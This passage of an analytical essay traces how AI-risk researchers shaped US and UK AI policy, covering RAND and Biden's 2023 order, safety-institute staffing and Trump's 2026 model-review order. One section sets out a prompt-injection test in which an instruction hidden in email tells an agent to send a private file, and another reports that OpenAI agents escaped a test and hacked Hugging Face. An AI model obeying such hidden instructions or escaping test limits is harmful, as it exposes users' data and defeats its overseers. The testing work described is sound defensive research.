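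The drafts Politico described best fit the route through former colleagues, since the people who wrote them held no government post and the drafts were not published. But personal ties may not explain why the White House wanted the drafts. RAND runs four research centres for the federal government, and an official with no friends there might still have asked it for help. The document-only test here is whether the White House would have used the same drafts from RAND researchers who had never worked at the White House.

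The published documents were mainly testimony to Congress, which any official could read.

### The six recommendations

In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) made six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. Cruz wrote that the executive order "captures all six". Two of the recommendations concern gene synthesis (making DNA to order), because a customer could order part of a dangerous virus.

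| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners of clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check who is using them for very large computations | Required reports on clusters; told the Commerce Department to propose reports and identity checks for foreign cloud customers; set no security standard for clusters | Partial |
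| Make developers protect their most powerful models from theft, perhaps starting at 10²⁶ operations | Required developers to report their protections, without setting a minimum | Partial |
| Have independent assessors check these models before, during and after training, and hold back unsafe ones | Required companies to report their own test results | Weak |
| Create a "safe harbor" in which companies and the government can share safety problems | Set up an advisory board on AI safety and security, but no safe harbor | None |
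| Make gene synthesis companies, and firms that sell the machines, check their customers | Ordered a framework to encourage checks, and tied federal research money to buying from firms that follow it | Partial |
| Require screening of synthetic DNA above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs | Included screening in the same framework, with no set length | Partial |

Cruz was right about the subjects of five of the six recommendations, but the order did not adopt any of them in full. It usually replaced a recommended requirement with a report or an incentive.

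The biggest omission from the order was the independent assessment, which Alstott compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. It was also the recommendation closest to licensing, which he had been promoting since April. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that he had asked recipients of his licensing plan to keep it "off the public internet". RAND's spokesman said this was because the plan was not yet final. If Alstott had decided what went into the order, he would presumably have included something like this plan. However, a president would probably have needed a new law to license AI models, so its absence does not show that officials rejected the idea.

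Cruz's letter is mainly about censorship. He described section 4 as a plan to control speech and suggested that RAND's drafting was part of it. Alstott's six recommendations don't mention speech or misinformation, and none of them covers the labelling of AI-generated content, which is the part of section 4 closest to Cruz's concern. Comparing the recommendations with section 4 therefore doesn't support Cruz's main accusation.

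Testimony by Matheny himself matches the order more closely. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony from June 2023, Matheny (2023) asked Congress to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and finished models. The order required reports on all three and used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that he had suggested for training runs. Politico reported that he also recommended licensing to the committee, but his written recommendations were for reports, tests and conditions in government contracts.

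Matheny's testimony could have influenced the order even if RAND is right that he had no role in writing it. The testimony had been public for four months, so borrowing from the published text would explain the order's similarity to it at least as well as Alstott's private drafts would.

### Who had proposed these things already

At least four of Alstott's six recommendations had precedents outside RAND.

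Identity checks for cloud customers go back to an order on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. Section 4 of the 2023 order explicitly builds on it. In the same month as Trump's order, Saif Khan's CSET paper on semiconductors suggested vetting large purchases of cloud computing. Matheny had not yet joined the White House or RAND, so the idea can't have come from his work in either job.

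The order told officials to draw on existing government guidance for both recommendations on gene synthesis. RAND may have helped get the subject into an order about AI, but it did not have to persuade the government that screening was worthwhile.

Outside checks on powerful models had many supporters. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) called for developers to register and report their work and for outside experts to examine their models. It also considered licensing. Its 24 authors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and CNAS. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Paul Scharre of CNAS, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley all wanted licensing.

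The White House would therefore have encountered most of these ideas even if RAND had sent it nothing. But the other proposals were not fully independent of RAND's circle. Anderljung and colleagues thanked Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, both of Open Philanthropy, for feedback, and Scharre's work had received an Open Philanthropy grant in 2020. The similarity between the proposals makes RAND look less important, but it is compatible with the broader claim that Open Philanthropy's grantees influenced the debate.

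### Which details point to RAND

So many people had proposed these policies that their inclusion in the order is weak evidence of RAND's influence, as was the case with the size of the Minuteman force. A rule for DNA longer than 50 base pairs would be much stronger evidence, because other people would be less likely to choose that exact length.

The order contains no such rule. Its reporting threshold for computing clusters doesn't match RAND's numbers either. A leading AI chip of 2023 could do roughly one or two thousand trillion operations a second, so a cluster needed between 50,000 and 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. Alstott had suggested 10,000 chips and Matheny 1,000. The order's drafters may have chosen a higher figure to spare smaller companies the paperwork.

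The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a better clue to RAND's influence, because it appears in both RAND testimonies and in the order. But Alstott described it as several times larger than any AI system yet made. It was therefore the next power of ten above existing models, and other specialists could have chosen it because they also wanted a round number that would cover only future models. The threshold is also no longer useful for tracing RAND's influence on later policies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ as a standard threshold for extra scrutiny, so a legislator could now adopt it without knowing that RAND had proposed it.

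The most distinctive wording in the order's definition of a dual-use model suggests a source other than RAND. Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of dangerous abilities, one of which was "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order's definition includes "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The two passages are unlikely to have been written independently. The order's other two examples, weapons for non-experts and powerful cyberattacks, are also on the paper's list. The paper's remaining example, personalised disinformation, is missing from the order's definition, which is another problem for Cruz's theory about censorship.

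None of the paper's authors listed RAND as an employer. An official may have copied the phrase from the paper, one of the authors may have advised the White House, or Alstott's group may have borrowed the phrase for its drafts. In the last case, RAND would have supplied the phrase but not invented it. If an official copied it, the paper passes the document-only test for that phrase.

The separate threshold for biological models, 10²³, could be the most useful detail for tracing RAND's role, because it is unusual and neither Alstott nor Matheny mentioned it in testimony. If a RAND draft from the summer of 2023 contained that figure and an earlier White House draft did not, that would be strong evidence that RAND supplied it. Cruz asked RAND to explain its drafting role and, as the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) notes, to list its meetings with federal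 employees between June and November 2023. That list would show who had access, but dated drafts would be needed to show what they did with it.

### Technical help or influence

RAND's defence is that it answered requests from policymakers, which is a large part of what the government pays it to do. An AI researcher interviewed by Politico thought RAND had gone further. The criticism, as quoted by Liberty Nation, was that RAND was the "initial recommender" of important provisions, when it should have been "simply helping the Biden administration draft and implement its own priorities". The researcher said this turned technical assistance into an "influence operation".

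The distinction is sensible, but a government request doesn't show which side of it RAND was on. An official can ask a think tank what an order should say, and the think tank then makes the first recommendation. If Cruz reported RAND's phrase "initial recommendations" correctly, it suggests that this happened with some provisions. The phrase and the substantial drafts make RAND's work sound like more than checking technical language.

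The evidence that RAND set the administration's priorities is much weaker. The White House had other sources for most of the ideas, left out the independent assessments and chose very different limits for computing clusters. Even the Trump administration, which revoked Biden's order, later sought early access to powerful models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a voluntary framework that gives the government access for up to 30 days before developers release a model to other trusted partners, and it rules out mandatory licensing.

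Without Alstott and his colleagues, the White House could have drawn on CNAS, CSET or *Frontier AI Regulation*, and would probably still have required reports on the largest models. RAND's most likely contribution is the duty to report computing clusters, since both of its witnesses had asked for it and it was a more specialised idea than testing models. Its researchers may have had the chance to contribute because of their old White House jobs, but no public evidence shows that officials would have ignored the same drafts from a RAND researcher they didn't know.

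## Who staffs the AI safety institutes

The 2023 executive order gave the Commerce Department new work on AI, some of it in the section that RAND helped draft. To do this work, the department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Both this institute and the British one needed people who could find out whether a new model was dangerous, and most people with experience doing this worked for AI companies or groups that study AI risk.

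Three years later, the British institute has far more money than the American centre. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year for Britain. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That sum would fund the American centre for 16 years. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads (an invented figure), the American allocation would pay for 40 people and the British budget for 320, with nothing left for computers.

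### Britain's institute and the Prime Minister

Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both the British institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. She could therefore explain the institute's technical work directly to the Prime Minister, much as Enthoven could explain his office's calculations to McNamara.

The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung was giving up both her full-time jobs for personal reasons and would become the institute's vice-chair. It credits her with a leading role in setting up the institute and building its technical research. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, also praised her for an AI deal with Ukraine and for the AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants companies to build data centres. Neither has much to do with catastrophic risk, so her job went well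 beyond it. Ministers tend to be generous to departing advisers, so their praise is better evidence of what she worked on than of what would have happened without her.

The government said it would choose a new adviser. If that person has different views and the Prime Minister's AI policy stays the same, Leung's influence was probably modest. The comparison will be imperfect because she still advises the government part-time.

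On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could advance faster than human control and called for a G20 agreement in 2027. The same day, the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), from its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

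This could be simple transmission, with Burnham repeating a warning the experts gave him. Selection is a weaker explanation than it was for McNamara, because the institute is older than Burnham's government. But he had other reasons to worry. He told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) recounts that in July, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Burnham might have given much the same warning without the institute. If the G20 proposal takes up the narrower point that safety methods are unproven for stronger systems, that will be a better sign of the institute's influence than general alarm.

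### The American institute under two presidents

Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, chose Elizabeth Kelly as the American institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists five more people she added to the leadership in April 2024, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI systems act as people intend.

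Christiano was the clearest example on the leadership team of someone from the AI-risk world. He was only one of seven leaders, but the others' titles covered areas such as operations, vision and international engagement. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes his job as designing and running tests of the most advanced models for "capabilities of national security concern". Counting the like-minded people on the team would therefore understate how much he could affect the institute's technical work.

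In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, turned the institute into CAISI. Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*, described the new centre as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. Lutnick complained at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But he kept the centre inside NIST and still wanted it to make sure AI systems were secure.

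Christiano worked there under both presidents, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He has since joined the foundation's board and the board's safety committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. OpenAI is one of the companies whose models a government testing centre is meant to check.

### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

Smith (2026) reports in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* that CAISI invited experts in March 2026 to express interest in working there. Later that month, NIST (2026) asked its advisory committee in a presentation how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster.

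In April the centre briefly had a director from the AI labs, Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, on Anthropic's technical staff. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that Burns started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. Anthropic was in a legal battle with the administration, and MeriTalk explains that the company had told the Pentagon its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

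*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder version, in which the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the steps to join. An official thanked him and said the department had decided to go in a different direction, but gave no reason.

In both accounts, Burns got the job and lost it within days, but they differ on who changed course. The Commerce Department presumably knew he had worked at Anthropic when it chose him, since the company was on his LinkedIn profile. A sudden discovery at the White House explains the timing better. The Post also reported that some senior people there had not heard about the choice beforehand, so they may have objected partly to being bypassed. Dean Ball, who had left the administration by then, wrote that Burns had "obviously" lost the job over Anthropic and called it a "dumb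 but predictable own goal".

Mitchell notes a report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's powerful new model, even though the Pentagon had declared the company a risk to its supply chain.

Chris Fall replaced Burns the same week. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House, and spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. His appointment shows who the next choice for the job was, which historians usually have to guess. Fall was an experienced manager of government science and Burns a researcher from an AI company, so the two could well have run the centre differently, but Burns's four days in the post were too few to show what he would have done.

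Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, although in April the department had presented him simply as the next director. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become head of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director. The department expected to announce a successor within weeks, but in November the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, still had no permanent director.

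By then the White House was taking closer control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports an October plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job. The Burns affair may have prompted the invitation, but the invitation could also have come first.

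A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The analysts of 1961 had influence because they were close to McNamara, but that closeness also made it hard for outsiders to tell their conclusions from his.

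### A political filter on hiring

McNamara removed Paul Nitze from his job because Nitze kept pursuing his own foreign policy. Burns had hardly had time to do anything similar, and if the Post is right, his last employer was enough to disqualify him. An episode like this affects which of the people who could do the job end up working at the centre.

Rejecting candidates because of where they have worked can change the mix of opinions among staff, even if nobody asks about opinions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people are qualified to test AI models for dangerous abilities. Thirty have worked at Anthropic, and 24 of those 30 want the law to require such tests. Of the other 70, 28 want the same, so support across the whole group is 52 per cent. If the government rules out everyone who has worked at Anthropic, support among the remaining candidates is 40 per cent. A researcher who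 surveyed the staff a year later might wrongly conclude that working for Trump had changed their minds.

The filter can also deter applicants. According to Ball, Burns gave up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for a job that lasted four days. People at AI companies who are considering a similar move have probably heard about it. The Associated Press mentions other departures from the centre but doesn't give the reasons, so it isn't clear how many people left because of politics.

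Christiano's case suggests that the White House screened staff on fairly narrow grounds. He had been publicly associated with AI risk for years and would have been an obvious first target if the White House had wanted to remove people for worrying about catastrophe, but he kept working after the change of president. Officials may have objected to Anthropic in particular, or they may have scrutinized a director more closely than technical staff, but one dismissal isn't enough evidence to tell which.

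In Britain, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while he was still chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan in September 2026 that this created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from passing to the company.

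Her complaint concerned a current employer, while Burns had left Anthropic and, by Ball's account, given up his shares. Clifford therefore had the more serious conflict of interest, but Burns lost his public post. The American decision is better explained by the administration's quarrel with Anthropic than by an attempt to keep the centre independent of industry.

### What the staff could decide for themselves

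Politicians set the American institute's mandate before Christiano joined. NIST traces it to Biden's executive order, issued nearly six months earlier. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 brought a new mandate and names NIST in more than 25 recommended actions. The March 2026 presentation lists most of the centre's projects next to the item of the plan they serve.

One item, for example, is to test whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The centre then published work on how models from the Chinese company DeepSeek advance the party's narratives. AI-risk researchers could have run such tests competently, but Christiano's job description contains no sign that these researchers asked for them.

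The institute ran tests for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities under both presidents. These abilities are close to what AI-risk researchers worry about, but the tests would probably have continued under almost any staff, because other parts of the government also wanted the results. The centre leads a taskforce on AI and national security whose members include the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

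AI-risk researchers could still have influenced the original mandate from outside, through RAND's work on the executive order, months before Christiano took office.

The staff had more freedom over methods, and they could use tests developed elsewhere. By March 2026 CAISI had agreements with several organisations, including RAND, Carnegie Mellon University, the biosecurity group SecureBio and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. These agreements let the centre use the organisations' unpublished tests, improve them and share the improved versions. Separate agreements with AI companies gave it early access to models and permission to attack them in ways the companies' terms of service would normally forbid.

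METR began as a team inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and he may have brought its methods into government. The government centre's agreement with METR is weak evidence that he did, because the centre had similar agreements with groups he had not founded, and more than 290 organisations had joined its research consortium. The evidence would be much stronger if the institute had adopted a METR test soon after he arrived, over the objections of colleagues who preferred another one.

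### How a hijacking test entered the institute

One of the institute's methods is easier to follow. AI agents can read a person's email and files and act on what they find, which gives an attacker a way to take control of them. A test for this kind of hijacking works as follows:

1. The tester gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising the day's email.
2. The tester hides an instruction in one of the messages, for example to send a private file to a stranger.
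3. The agent reads the messages while doing its task.
4. The tester checks whether the agent followed the hidden instruction.

Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, published a collection of such tests, called AgentDojo, with its code in 2024. The American institute improved the code, described its first experiments in January 2025 and released the improved version. Its staff also built a copy of Google's office software from scratch and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files.

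They then worked on a weakness in the usual tests. A fixed list of attacks makes a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker can keep trying new ones. Suppose that each attack has a 5 per cent chance of working and that the attempts are independent. An attacker who tries 20 of them will succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64 per cent.

The institute's system uses a search loosely modelled on evolution. It tries many attacks, keeps the most successful, varies them and tries again. The system measures how much of this effort it takes to break each model, and the institute reported that Chinese models were considerably more vulnerable than American ones.

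The American government could use AgentDojo without hiring the Swiss researchers behind it, so AgentDojo passes the document-only test. The institute did need staff who could recognise good code and improve it, but many computer security specialists could have done that, whatever they thought about human extinction. Under the replacement test, then, there is little reason to credit AI-risk researchers in particular. The later search system more likely depended on the skill of the institute's staff, but NIST's presentation doesn't name who built it.

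The hijacking work began under Biden and continued under Trump, when the centre also used it to compare Chinese and American models. Its staff could keep much of their method even though the politicians in charge now wanted to learn different things from it.

Published code and results also help outsiders trace influence. The British AI Security Institute reports that recent open models, whose weights anyone can download, match the cyber abilities of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap it measured was six to ten months. A minister who quoted those figures would almost certainly have got them from the institute, directly or through someone else.

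The American centre no longer leaves such public evidence. On 26 June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on advanced models, and the Associated Press wrote in November that publication had stopped. The centre can still pass results to other agencies, and the three officials bound for the White House could take their knowledge with them. If one of those results changes a decision, the evidence will be in internal records that the public can't read.

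## What happens to policies when the people leave

Outsiders who can't read an agency's internal records can still see what happens to its policies after particular people leave. A policy that depended on those people should then weaken, so if it survives, or comes back under officials with other ties, something else must be supporting it.

What happens to a policy after its advocates leave is better evidence of what keeps it going than of what started it. The targeting options that McNamara's analysts wanted stayed in the war plan after he gave up the no-cities doctrine, because rewriting the plan was so much work. By then the options no longer depended on the analysts, though they might never have existed without them.

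A policy's reversal under a new president is weak evidence that it depended on departed staff, because a new president changes the staff and the government's priorities together. If, to use invented figures, new presidents reverse 80 per cent of the policies that depended on departed staff and 70 per cent of those that didn't, a reversal multiplies the odds that a policy depended on its staff by only about 1.1 (0.8 ÷ 0.7). Departures under the same president are better evidence, because the president's priorities are more likely to stay the same. If a policy lapses half the time when essential staff leave mid-term, and a tenth of the time when other staff leave, a lapse multiplies the odds that the departed staff were essential by five.

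### PPBS without McNamara's analysts

Hitch left the Pentagon in 1965, McNamara in 1968 and Enthoven in January 1969, when Richard Nixon became president. Nixon's first Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, kept PPBS but let the services write their own programmes, which Enthoven's old office then reviewed.

With the change, the analysts lost the advantage of writing the first draft. Under the new process, the argument over Minuteman, for example, would have started from the Air Force's 2,300 missiles, and the Secretary's staff would have had to justify each cut. McNamara had started from 900 and made the Air Force justify additions.

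The analysts' power weakened when McNamara left, as we would expect if it came from him. Their office's decline is weaker evidence that he needed them, because Laird might have curbed the office even if Enthoven had stayed to run it.

The budgeting system lasted much longer. According to *Support for the Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform Commission*, by Whitley, Bexfield and colleagues, the Pentagon has used evolving versions of it for more than 60 years and now calls it PPBE, with an E for "execution". The introduction to a separate report by Whitley suggests why it lasted, crediting the system with "cementing the Secretary's control over department operations". That control gives later Secretaries a good reason to keep the system, even if they have never heard of Charles Hitch. The introduction also lists the usual complaints that the system is bureaucratic,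 slow, cumbersome and expensive.

In its defence authorisation act for the 2022 fiscal year, Congress created a commission to study the system. The Commission on PPBE Reform (2024) worked for two years, and its first recommendation was to replace PPBE with a new "Defense Resourcing System". Its summary says that strategy should determine spending in a more rigorous and "analytically informed way". Hitch wanted much the same in 1961. The commissioners may have inherited the aim from his system, which had been in use for six decades, but almost anyone reforming a military budget would want it to follow strategy.

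Congress then ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to oversee the commission's recommendations. Under Trump, the Department of Defense's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform and Other Budget Execution Flexibilities* (2025) promised to modernise PPBE, mainly for speed and flexibility. *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform*, a web page published under the department's newer name, the Department of War, still describes this work as in progress. After years of trying to fix or replace the system, officials still use it to write the budget.

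### Andrew Marshall's 41 years

Andrew Marshall is the opposite case, because he stayed in one job under eight presidents. He joined RAND in 1949 and worked for Henry Kissinger on the National Security Council staff in the early 1970s. He then became the first director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and held the post from 16 November 1973 to 5 January 2015, according to a Department of Defense list of key officials (2026).

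Net assessment compares American military strength with that of rivals, including trends and each side's weaknesses, often looking 20 or 30 years ahead. According to a CNAS article (2025), the office came out of an agreement between Kissinger and James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense. Like Hitch and Matheny, they gave the job to someone whose thinking they knew. Kissinger had already employed Marshall, and Schlesinger was another former RAND analyst.

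Marshall probably formed most of his ideas before he entered government service, as Schutte (2015) finds in *Casting Net Assessment*, a biography of Marshall's earlier life. Schutte, an Air Force officer who interviewed Marshall twice, also believes that Marshall greatly influenced defence policy. But the biography ends where the Office of Net Assessment begins, so it doesn't trace that influence through particular decisions.

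Marshall may have lasted 41 years because one Secretary after another valued his advice, or because he was easy to leave alone. Enthoven's office helped McNamara deny the services the weapons they wanted, which made it a target when McNamara left. Marshall's office wrote studies and controlled no one's budget. It was also small and often secretive, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), so it probably made fewer enemies.

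Marshall also influenced China's military, which could not hire him and had to rely on documents. Schutte quotes Chen Zhou, a Chinese general and the main author of several of his country's defence white papers, as saying "We translated every word he wrote." Marshall's Pentagon job probably still mattered, since Chinese officers had more reason to translate him than to translate an unknown professor with the same ideas.

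After Marshall retired, Jim Baker, a former Air Force officer, ran the office for ten years. Baker's appointment reflected the new Secretary's interest in near-term threats as well as the distant future, according to *The Washington Post*, as cited in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). The office's long view may therefore have owed something to Marshall personally, though again the change of Secretary could also explain the difference.

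On 13 March 2025 Pete Hegseth, Trump's Secretary of Defense, abolished the office. He reassigned its staff, cancelled its contracts and asked for a plan, due within 30 days, to rebuild it around his own priorities. A month earlier, Senator Chuck Grassley had complained of "financial waste" and asked to see which net assessments the office had produced since 2007. Andrew Krepinevich, a former member of Marshall's staff, defended the office in the CNAS article and called for an urgent rethink.

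Hegseth restored the office that October with a smaller budget. The official list from April 2026 still shows the director's post as abolished. The restored office may lack the direct line to the Secretary that Marshall had, or the list may be out of date.

Marshall's retirement does little to explain why the office closed ten years later. He may have been harder to remove than his successor, since the office narrowly survived an attempt to cut it in 2013, when he was 92 and still in charge. But that is weak evidence, because it is a single case and Hegseth was not yet Secretary.

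### Biden's order and the chip controls

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office, according to Mondaq. Three days later he signed another order undoing many of Biden's other efforts on AI. The Information reports that he asked David Sacks, the venture investor who had become his AI adviser, whether this would put the country in the lead, and Sacks said "Absolutely."

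The officials who had worked on Biden's AI order left with him, and Trump revoked the order at once. But Trump had promised lighter regulation of AI and would almost certainly have revoked the order no matter who had drafted it. The revocation is therefore very weak evidence for or against RAND's influence.

The revocation ended Biden's instruction to make companies report on their largest models, but the Commerce Department kept testing models that companies volunteered. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) describes this programme as already running when Trump changed course in June 2026. Paul Christiano, one of the programme's original staff, stayed on under Trump. The companies' willingness to take part and Lutnick's interest in secure AI helped the programme survive, and Christiano's presence may have helped too.

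Buchanan, Chhabra and the others who had worked on the 2022 chip controls had left the government by the end of January 2025. Trump's officials rescinded Biden's last chip rule, which covered worldwide sales, and Trump let Nvidia sell more chips to China, but the 2022 controls were still in force in April 2026.

One would expect roughly this from the history of the controls. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment had support in both parties before CSET's researchers took office, while the ban on selling AI chips to China owed much more to them. After they left, Trump loosened the restrictions on chip sales. But Nvidia had a strong interest in those sales and Trump had his own views on trade, so he might have done the same even if Buchanan's whole group had stayed in government.

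### From Mythos to the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. If such review had depended on people from CSET, RAND or Horizon, his second administration should have been one of the least likely to ask for it, because its leading AI advisers, Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, came from Silicon Valley.

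The change began with Mythos, the Anthropic model that could find weaknesses in software very quickly. Anthropic limited access to it in April because hackers could have used it against power grids, banks and hospitals. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, was not directly responsible for testing AI, but he worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns and helped reopen contact with Anthropic.

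Officials then spent weeks negotiating an order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes several disputes among them. The Commerce Department wanted to keep control of testing, and the intelligence agencies wanted it for themselves. Kevin Hassett, who ran the National Economic Council, suggested approving AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and Wiles rebuked him on social media. The resulting draft would have let companies voluntarily submit models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they supported it.

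On 21 May Trump called off the signing while company executives were travelling to the ceremony. Sacks had phoned him that day, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had made similar calls. According to a Politico report that Kahn cites, Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would work as licensing in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

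Trump signed a new version 12 days later. In an interview KNKX published as *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review*, Alondra Nelson, who ran science policy in Biden's White House, pointed out that the 90 days had become 30.

It is hard to tell how much Sacks's departure changed policy, even though Trump stayed in office. Sacks stepped down as AI adviser in late March, and within two months the administration was ready to sign an order on testing. But Mythos appeared in April, so the policy might have changed even if he had kept his job. He also stayed involved. He attended official briefings on the order the week it was to be signed, reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it, and then persuaded the president to put it off.

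### Shared circumstances or transmission

Shared circumstances plausibly explain the order. Bessent, Wiles and Hassett had not come through the AI-risk network, and all three became more open to some government role after the same event. Intelligence agencies and bank executives were alarmed too. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release.

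The details of the order point the same way.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies do | Report training plans, security and test results | Offer the model itself, for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners |
| Compulsory? | Yes | No |
| Which models | Those above a set amount of computing power in training | Those with advanced hacking abilities, above a threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency |
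| Dangers named in the definition | Weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control | Cyberattacks |
| Large computing clusters | Owners must report them | Not covered |
| Who runs it | Commerce Department | Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, consulting Commerce and others |

The later White House order revived the idea of examining dangerous models before release but left out most of the details that specialists had supplied in 2023. Its published text sets no threshold for computing power and doesn't mention biological models or loss of human control. Someone adapting Biden's order would probably have kept at least one of these. The later order is about hacking, as one would expect from officials who started from Mythos.

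This suggests that the researchers of 2023 influenced how Biden's policy worked more than whether a government would eventually want to see such models. They may also have led a government to want this sooner, since the Biden administration acted more than two years before a model like Mythos existed.

The two policies were partly connected, though. Nelson said that the US AI Safety Institute had already offered the "exact same sort of preview". She had worked for Biden and had some motive to describe Trump's order as a return to Biden's policy, but Insurance Journal's account of the Commerce programme supports her. Trump's officials could build on existing agreements and test methods, some of which AI-risk researchers had helped to develop.

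People from the old network may also have influenced the new policy from outside government, through Anthropic. Mythos became a national security problem partly because the company said it was one, restricted the model and shared it with the government. Chhabra now works for Anthropic and Buchanan advises it. Either could have helped explain Mythos to officials, but there is no public record of what they told anyone.

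The government's treatment of a rival model supports this possibility. In tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos. Kahn writes that the American government still paid less attention to how widely OpenAI shared its model. If officials had been reacting only to what the models could do, they would probably have treated the two more alike. They may have been following Anthropic's warning, or they may simply have distrusted Anthropic more.

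Outside groups also kept up the pressure. The day after the postponement, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, published a poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The institute wanted that result, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But Kahn notes that many other polls had found Americans uneasy about AI.

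On balance, the administration acted in 2026 more because of Mythos than because of any adviser. The earlier researchers' contribution was probably the testing centre, which the government already had and could argue over. Without it, the intelligence agencies would still have wanted to see Mythos, but they might have taken longer to agree on a system for later models.

### Why the order was voluntary

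Biden had used an existing law to make companies report. Trump could have tried the same, but he chose a voluntary system and added the clause against compulsory licensing. The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models at all. It said such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

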